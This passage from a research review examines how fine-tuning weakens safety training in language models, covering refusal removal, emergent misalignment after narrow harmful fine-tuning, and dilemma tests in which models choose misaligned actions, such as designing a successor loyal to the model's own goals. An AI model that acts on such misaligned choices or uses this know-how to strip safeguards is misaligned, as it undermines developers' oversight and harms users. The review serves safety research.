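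Fine-tuning then sharpened only part of the network. In the last layer's final feed-forward matrix, the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusals rose by a factor of 11.2, while the middle layers became even flatter. In a similar experiment with science questions, the last layer's value rose by a factor of only 1.2. A lower probability of refusing would by itself raise the eigenvalue, so the sharpening could be a result of the safety damage instead of its cause. However, a lower probability alone would tend to raise curvature in every layer, so it doesn't easily explain why the middle layers flattened.

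### From recognizing a harmful request to refusing it

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to route harmful requests to refusals, and that fine-tuning breaks this routing near the output. They looked for the break with the logit lens, which decodes the model's intermediate state after each layer as if it were the final one, showing which words the model favours at that stage. In the fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and went higher.

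They also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the answer begins. Copying the state after the last layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. A figure this high is almost guaranteed, because only a normalization step and the conversion to word scores remain after that point. It shows that the damage had happened by the end of the network, but doesn't show that it happened in the last layer. Copying states from earlier layers provides better evidence. It restored less of the preference, which suggests that later layers were still overriding the copied states.

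Refusal may be strongest in earlier layers even if fine-tuning interrupts it in the last ones, because a signal that forms in the middle of a network can fail to reach the output. Guo and colleagues looked for where fine-tuning interrupts refusals, whereas the transplants that favoured layers 8–11 tested which weights can add refusals to another model.

Refusals also came back easily, which supports this account. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% in both model families. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Learning to refuse from scratch would probably take more data, but a fair test would give the same 10 examples to a model that had never had safety training. Guo and colleagues also made the models refuse more often without further training by starting each answer with a phrase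 such as "I'm sorry". This reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. This result is weaker evidence because almost any language model tends to continue an apology with a refusal.

If the routing account is right, refusals should suffer much more than general knowledge. In the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.1% to 47.2%, although Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild. The matching Qwen model is a better example of selective damage, because its MMLU score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7% while its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% to 67.5%.

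### Whether the first steps avoid the sensitive directions

The theorem by Awasthi and colleagues gives a simpler explanation. If outputs on harmless and harmful requests depend on overlapping combinations of weights, a gradient step on harmless data immediately changes the answers to harmful requests, even without curvature.

In the two-weight example, even a small direct overlap matters more than curvature at first. Let the task loss be −x − 0.1y − 0.1xy, so the first gradient tilts slightly towards y. At t = 0.1, the tilt has moved y by 0.01 and the curvature has moved it by 0.0005. With k = 100, the safety loss is about 0.0055, compared with 0.0000125 from curvature alone. Curvature contributes less to y than the tilt does until t = 2, when their contributions are equal.

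Keeping the weights close to the starting checkpoint does not remove this kind of damage. Awasthi and colleagues trained a small attention model with a penalty for moving away from its pre-trained weights. The weights moved much less, but when the overlap was large, outputs on the other inputs still changed a lot. Their bound covers only the size of the change, not whether it is harmful, so greater overlap could in principle make a model refuse more often. Nobody has yet confirmed the theory for refusals in a large language model.

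Wang and colleagues' measurements are closer to real safety fine-tuning. If training avoided the dangerous directions at first and curvature then bent it towards them, the drift should start slowly and speed up. In the two-phase decline described in the previous section, the drift instead started fast and slowed down, although the damage did come late, as the fourth-power law suggests. This doesn't directly refute the curvature explanation, because the researchers found the dangerous directions by training on harmful examples, not from the Fisher matrix.

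The choice of harmless examples also affects the damage. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. After fine-tuning on them, three versions of Llama gave unsafe answers in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 63% to 83% after fine-tuning on random examples. With a second selection method, the range was 62% to 71%, and one version did worse than with random examples. Direct overlap with harmful training therefore seems to explain part of the damage. Curvature may explain some of the rest, but so could overlap that the comparison missed, because it measured similarity along only one direction, the gradient of a single harmful dataset.

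### "Inevitable" on paper

Max Springer and colleagues describe the damage as "structurally inevitable" under their condition, but their proof has a gap. They estimate the safety loss with a quadratic formula whose error can be as large as a constant times t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, the order of the loss they are trying to prove, so the error could cancel that loss.

A change to the two-weight example shows that this can happen. The original safety loss is a straight valley, whose floor runs along y = 0. Replace it with a valley whose floor curves:

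safety loss = (k/2) × (y − cx²/2)²

This has the same Fisher matrix at the starting point as before, and the task loss is unchanged, so the model satisfies the Alignment Instability Condition with the same values. But the training path, where x ≈ t and y ≈ ct²/2, now nearly follows the valley floor. The table compares ordinary training with a defence that prevents y from changing.

| Safety valley | Training | Safety loss at t = 1 | Safety loss at t = 2 |
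|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Ordinary | 0.125 | 2 |
| Straight | y held at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curved | Ordinary | 0.0000008 | 0.0002 |
| Curved | y held at 0 | 0.125 | 2 |

Ordinary training does almost no damage in the curved valley, so the three parts of the condition don't guarantee the fourth-power law. In an appendix, Max Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive directions to rotate during training, but they require the turning rate γ to outweigh the rotation, which it does not do in the curved valley.

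The table also supports one of their practical warnings. A defence that finds the sensitive directions once and blocks movement along them works perfectly in the straight valley. In the curved valley, it causes the damage it was meant to prevent, because the safe path has moved. This is a reason to keep updating such a defence during training. Constraints on direction can still work, though. Yang and colleagues' penalty on movement across a fixed alignment direction kept harmful scores low over a hundredfold range of penalty strengths.

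Even where the law holds, it gives only a lower bound on the damage, and only for training times below some unspecified limit. The damage can be far too small to matter. In the straight valley, lowering c from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the loss at t = 2 from 2 to 0.0002, which no refusal test would detect. The proof also assumes gradient flow, while most developers use Adam.

### Harmless fine-tuning in practice

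Some harmless fine-tuning does no measurable damage to safety. Max Springer and colleagues write that every fine-tuning run made the models more harmful, but two of their Llama runs did not raise the harmfulness score. These runs trained low-rank adapters on dialogue summaries and mathematics problems, and both scored 1.10, compared with 1.11 before training. Safety may still have fallen by an amount too small for the judge to detect. Whether a harmless dataset does serious damage also depends on the base model.

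Guo and colleagues found that adapters had a similar advantage on small datasets, but a smaller one on large datasets. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| Starting model | Before | All weights, 100 examples | Adapter, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | Adapter, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
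| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, original | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Both original models became slightly safer after fine-tuning on 100 examples with an adapter, but in the Llama version with only 256 safety examples, unsafe answers rose from 0% to 24.5%. A variant of sharpness-aware minimization also helped, but less than adapters did. With this method, the unsafe answer rate after 100 examples was 63.3% for the original Llama and 32.7% for the original Qwen.

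When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, three of the four models in the table were slightly safer after training on 5,000 examples than on 100. A law in which damage keeps growing with the fourth power of time cannot describe this. Earlier studies also disagree about the effect of longer training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites one that found slightly less harmfulness after five passes through the data than after one, and another that found harmfulness generally increased with more passes. Developers therefore can't use the law to calculate how many steps of harmless fine-tuning are safe.

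## Safety after the same fine-tuning of different starting models

Developers who have settled on their fine-tuning data still have to choose a starting model. To compare candidates, they need to fine-tune each one on the same data with the same settings, then measure its safety. This is difficult because a fine-tuned model's safety score also depends on chance and on the choice of test.

### How much scores vary by chance

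The 150 checkpoints in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* give an idea of how much chance affects a fine-tuned model's safety. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on the Alpaca and Dolly instructions, using low-rank adapters. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a standard test, that a model fulfilled.

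The largest gap between seeds came after four passes on Dolly, when one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another 82%. For five values from a normal distribution, a range of nine points suggests a standard deviation of about four. If two starting models both varied this much and each were fine-tuned once, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points to be statistically significant at the 95% level. With five seeds for each model, the averages would have to differ by about 5 points.

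The gap in harmfulness between two starting models can also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average harmfulness of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

Fifty of the checkpoints come from a control experiment in which Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions. Its harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers, and fell after one pass on the Dolly questions. The damage therefore seems to depend on how much the answers differ from what the model would write itself. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* similarly argues that the individual examples whose answers differ most from the aligned model's predictions do the most to undo its safety training. If so, the same dataset can do less damage to a model that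 already writes in its style than to one that doesn't, even with identical settings.

### How the test can change the conclusion

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models on the same datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, marked as harmful.

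| Fine-tuning data | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the smaller Qwen model gave about 20 percentage points more harmful answers than the larger one. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the gap was 1.5 points. A developer who rejected the smaller model because of its initial score would have overestimated the difference after fine-tuning. However, the adapter rank, the layers trained and the number of passes can differ between columns, because the table uses the checkpoint with the best task accuracy for each model and dataset.

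The alarming ARC scores for the Qwen models are misleading. These models had learned to answer with a single letter and did the same in response to harmful requests, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. BoolQ caused similar problems, so the low Qwen scores in that row may also be misleading.

Even when a model's answers are coherent, the choice of benchmark can reverse the result. After fine-tuning on mathematics, Llama 8B looked much safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. SORRY-Bench includes borderline categories such as unqualified medical advice, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the BeaverTails-Intent prompts for their clearly harmful intent. The model may have become more careful with some kinds of request and less careful with others.

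Measured safety also depends on the judge. Between the first and fifth passes on Alpaca, Llama 1B gave fewer answers that Llama Guard classified as harmful, but it complied with more requests according to SORRY-Bench's own judge. The two measures can disagree because an answer can comply with a request and still be harmless.

How well a defence works also depends on the starting model. SafeLoRA projects an adapter's update onto the difference between a model's aligned and unaligned weights. It made both Llama models safer but usually reduced their accuracy somewhat. But for Qwen 8B on the science questions, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that even the safest version of SafeLoRA led to harmful answers more often than ordinary fine-tuning did (6.6% compared with 5.7%).

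### Four models with different reading about AI

Existing models differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely shows which difference matters. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built four models with 6.9 billion weights and varied only the text about AI in their training data. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most documents about AI removed. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. All four then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by preference optimization.

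The safety test consisted of short dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows the percentage of 2,671 such questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pre-training text | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
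|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 41 | 34 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51 | 27 | 21 |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The middle column is the fairer comparison with the first, because the researchers also told the untuned models that they were AI. By this measure, post-training barely changed three of the models, and the model trained on text about well-behaved AI kept almost all of its advantage.

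The model trained on text about misbehaving AI was the least safe of the four before post-training and the second safest after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. But they trained only one model of each kind, since each cost about $35,000, so chance could explain this result.

The timing of the exposure also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers trained copies of the finished ordinary model on one billion more tokens, less than 0.2% of the 550 billion it had already been trained on. Half of the new tokens came from synthetic documents about AI. The copy trained on documents about aligned AI then chose the misaligned action 1% of the time, and the copy trained on documents about misaligned AI chose it 74% of the time. After identical post-training on about four billion tokens, the rates were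 9% and 43% with the "helpful, honest and harmless" prompt.

These two starting checkpoints were close together in training, but they still behaved differently after ordinary post-training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, small random changes to OLMo-1B's weights had much weaker effects, whereas the extra billion tokens moved the weights in a direction chosen to change the answers to these dilemmas.

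Because the researchers controlled the pre-training data, this is much stronger evidence of causation than a comparison of existing models. But the test is narrow, because the synthetic documents describe situations like those in the test questions, so the models trained on them had already seen similar material. On 1,503 questions from a textbook that the researchers had held back, the final rates followed the same order, at 31%, 23%, 15% and 7%. Even so, the models only chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in a real system.

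### Why the advantage disappeared

Tice and colleagues also trained adapters for all four models on narrow sets of harmful data, containing bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. These kinds of data produce emergent misalignment, and every model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, after training on risky financial advice, the model pre-trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The rates of harmful answers differed between models, but none of the four kinds of pre-training consistently did best.

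The two-weight model from the earlier sections shows how the starting point can matter for one procedure but not another. We can define the safety score as the model's output on the input (1, −1), where higher is safer, and compare two starting models.

| Starting weights | Score at the start | Score after training (1, 1) to give 3 | Score after training (1, −1) to give −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −3 |
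| (1.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2 | −3 |

Training on (1, 1) moves both models by the same amount in a direction that does not affect the score, so the second model stays safer. Training on (1, −1) changes the score and takes both models to the same weights, (−1, 2), so the difference in safety disappears. The outcomes differ because each procedure has its own training map, with its own Jacobian.

Ordinary post-training may have worked like the first procedure. Its safety data mostly concerned users' requests for dangerous or toxic material, so little of it would change how a model chooses in dilemmas about deception or power. Training on the harmful examples sharply raised the rate of misaligned choices, even though those examples did not contain such dilemmas either. This would be expected if giving bad advice and choosing in the dilemmas depend on overlapping combinations of weights. This explanation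 fits the results, but Tice and colleagues did not test it.

### Predicting emergent misalignment from the starting model

A model's internal state before harmful fine-tuning helps predict which questions it will later answer badly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned models with 14 to 32 billion weights on insecure code or bad advice. They then asked each one 822 questions from real users that could have a harmful answer. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations, the numbers its units produce while it reads, were from the average activations for the fine-tuning prompts.

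The closer a question was to the fine-tuning data, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.731 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.067 for the models before harmful fine-tuning, so the pattern was not just a result of the models already answering the nearby questions badly.

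Distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer less well than the average Pearson correlation of −0.718 reported by Li and colleagues suggests. They sorted the questions by distance, averaged the harmfulness scores in groups of up to 20 and calculated the correlation between groups. Averaging removes much of the noise. If the relationship is linear, −0.718 between groups of 20 would correspond to only about −0.22 between individual questions. They also report the layer that gave the strongest correlation in each case, although many other layers showed the same pattern.

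The correlation also does not show that a question's distance from the training data affects whether the answer is harmful. For the three advice datasets, questions close to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer. The insecure-code data showed no strong link between closeness and open-endedness, so open-endedness cannot be the whole explanation. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as code instead of advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average, so the format of the data has an effect. To show that the starting model's representations also have an effect, researchers would have to alter them before fine-tuning, as Yang and Park did in their geometry experiment, and check whether the harmful answers moved to different questions.

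The bigger limitation for a developer choosing a starting model is that the correlation compares questions within one model, so it does not show which of two models will become more misaligned. It could still help the developer decide which questions to test after fine-tuning.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studied an earlier checkpoint, the pre-trained model before any instruction tuning, mostly using Qwen models with 32 billion weights. Across 1,414 general questions, the pre-trained model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the scores after harmful fine-tuning, so they explain about 9% of the variation. Activations predicted 20% to 50% of it. Activations from the pre-trained model and the later instruction-tuned model could both be used for prediction, so much of the information may concern the question rather than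 a specific checkpoint.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for a way to learn the narrow task with less broad harm. If fine-tuning could reach several different solutions, a small change in the starting model might decide which one it reached. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but stayed better aligned. A few runs seemed to succeed, but their advantage shrank as the researchers tested more answers, as one would expect from noise.

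This is weak evidence against there being several solutions, because the search used one model and one dataset and varied only the schedule, not the starting checkpoint. In most of the runs, broad misalignment also grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. Two starting models can reach different losses after the same number of steps, so a fair comparison should also report the loss.

### When pre-training matters more

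In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) controlled the whole training process, using an artificial language. Each task has two acceptable answers. For example, one task presents a sequence of steps, and the model can answer with either the first or the last. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither is harmful. They pre-trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on a mixture of both answers, fine-tuned it to give the aligned ones, and then trained it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one subject area. They tested whether the misaligned answer spread to other subject areas.

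| Misaligned answers in pre-training | Spread, easiest task | Spread, hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| Between 32.5% and 100% | 15–18% throughout | Rose from about 7% to 15% |

The starting model hardly mattered for the easiest task, but for the hardest, its pre-training roughly doubled the spread of misalignment beyond the fine-tuned area. The misalignment rate outside that area also rose from 20% to 37% of the rate inside it, so greater misalignment inside the area could explain only part of the increase.

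Misalignment generally spread further for tasks that the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model uses the same mechanism for a well-learned task in every subject area, so changing the answer in one area changes it everywhere. A poorly learned task may rely on separate mechanisms in different areas, so pre-training can influence the result more. The researchers varied the pre-training mixture themselves, so its effect is causal within this setting. The setting is tiny and involves no concept of harm, so the results can help in choosing what to test in real models but not in predicting how large the effect would be.

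### Elasticity

None of these results explain why safety training is easier to undo than the training that came before it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return an aligned model to the behaviour it learned in pre-training.

Their argument treats a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, so a higher loss on a dataset means worse compression. A model of limited size that has to compress a huge dataset and a tiny one does best overall by favouring the huge one. Suppose the model has compressed a pre-training set and a much smaller safety set, and someone adds a little new data. According to the theorem, compression of both sets gets worse, and the change is inversely proportional to the size of the set:

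size of dataset × change in loss ≈ the same for both datasets

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further under the same pull. With 3 trillion tokens of pre-training and 300 million tokens of safety training, the ratio of pre-training to safety data is 10,000, so new data that raised the loss on pre-training text by 0.00001 would raise the loss on the safety data by about 0.1.

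The theorem describes a model that has compressed all the datasets together as well as its size allows. But developers train on the datasets one after another, so the most recent data can have far more influence than their size suggests. The formula also does not include the starting checkpoint, learning rate or number of steps, so it gives the same result for two models with the same data but different weights. Ji and colleagues regard their assumption about how the data are distributed as the main theoretical weakness.

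In one experiment, three checkpoints were saved during fine-tuning, and each was trained on answers written by the others. Loss was lower when a later checkpoint was trained on an earlier one's answers than the other way round. This held in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, with gaps from 0.0002 to 0.096. But loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the earlier checkpoints may simply have written more predictable text.

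In a second, more striking experiment, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but they lost their safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. Unsafe examples teach unsafe behaviour directly, so the decline does not prove that the models were reverting to their pre-trained state.

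Tice and colleagues ran a cleaner test by training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of harmless data, made up of multiple-choice questions and Python code. If the models were elastic, the one pre-trained on text about misbehaving AI should have drifted back towards its original 51%. Instead, it and the other models stayed near their post-training levels. However, earlier training had already included the multiple-choice questions, so this may have been an unusually mild test. Harmless fine-tuning does remove refusals in other models, but the curvature explanation accounts for that without any pull towards pre-training.

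### Traces of earlier fine-tuning

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models also return quickly from bad behaviour. They fine-tuned base models with 2 to 8 billion weights on misaligned answers, and a few steps on benign data removed most of the effect. Elasticity could explain this too, if the base models were milder to begin with. But Huang and colleagues derive the rebound from the model's current answers instead. In the simplest version of their formula, if p is the probability of a safe answer, the rebound is

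−p × (concentration of safe answers) + (1 − p) × (concentration of unsafe answers)

Concentration is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 1 if every answer begins with the same token and 0.1 if the answers are spread evenly over ten tokens.

When p is 0.9 and the unsafe answers have a concentration of 0.1, the rebound is −0.89 for a model that has learned one stock refusal and −0.08 for a model whose refusals are spread over ten openings. A model with varied refusals should therefore keep them longer. In the experiments, models that had learned refusals from a fixed template lost their safety faster than models with more varied training, even when the later data were ordinary Alpaca instructions. The researchers could not measure the terms of the formula directly in models of this size, so they describe the results as consistent with the theory.

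They also found an effect that a pull towards pre-training does not fully explain. They gave copies of a model different amounts of safety training, then trained them on unsafe answers until their safety scores were back near the original level. When safety training resumed, the copies that had received more of it the first time relearned safe behaviour faster. Similarly, a model that seemed cured of emergent misalignment became misaligned again within a few steps of training on misaligned data.

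The copies came from the same pre-trained model and had similar safety scores, but responded differently to the same fine-tuning, as Yang and Park's models did. A developer choosing between a repaired model and one that never misbehaved should therefore consider their training histories as well as their scores.

### Larger starting models

The evidence on model size conflicts. Ji and colleagues compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights and found that the larger models lost their safety training faster at first. They also found that TinyLlama lost it faster at first when pre-trained on more tokens, from 2 trillion to 3 trillion, though checkpoints from one run may also differ in their learning rates.

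*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment by applying the same kinds of narrow fine-tuning to 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights. Only two consistently became misaligned across random seeds. Larger models were more susceptible, and the correlation between size and misalignment reached 0.90 with medical data. Stopping training early often avoided the problem, so a number of steps that is safe for one starting model may be too many for another.

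*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between model size and susceptibility. Two recent models, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, and the Qwen model hardly changed. Schreiber and Goldstein used different models and measures. They emphasise consistency across seeds, whereas *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adjusts each change for how far the score could have moved.

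Size may not be the cause in either study, because large and small models from different developers also differ in their data and safety training. Tice and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the pre-training data while keeping the architecture fixed, and Askin and colleagues did the same in their artificial language, but none of their models had more than 6.9 billion weights.
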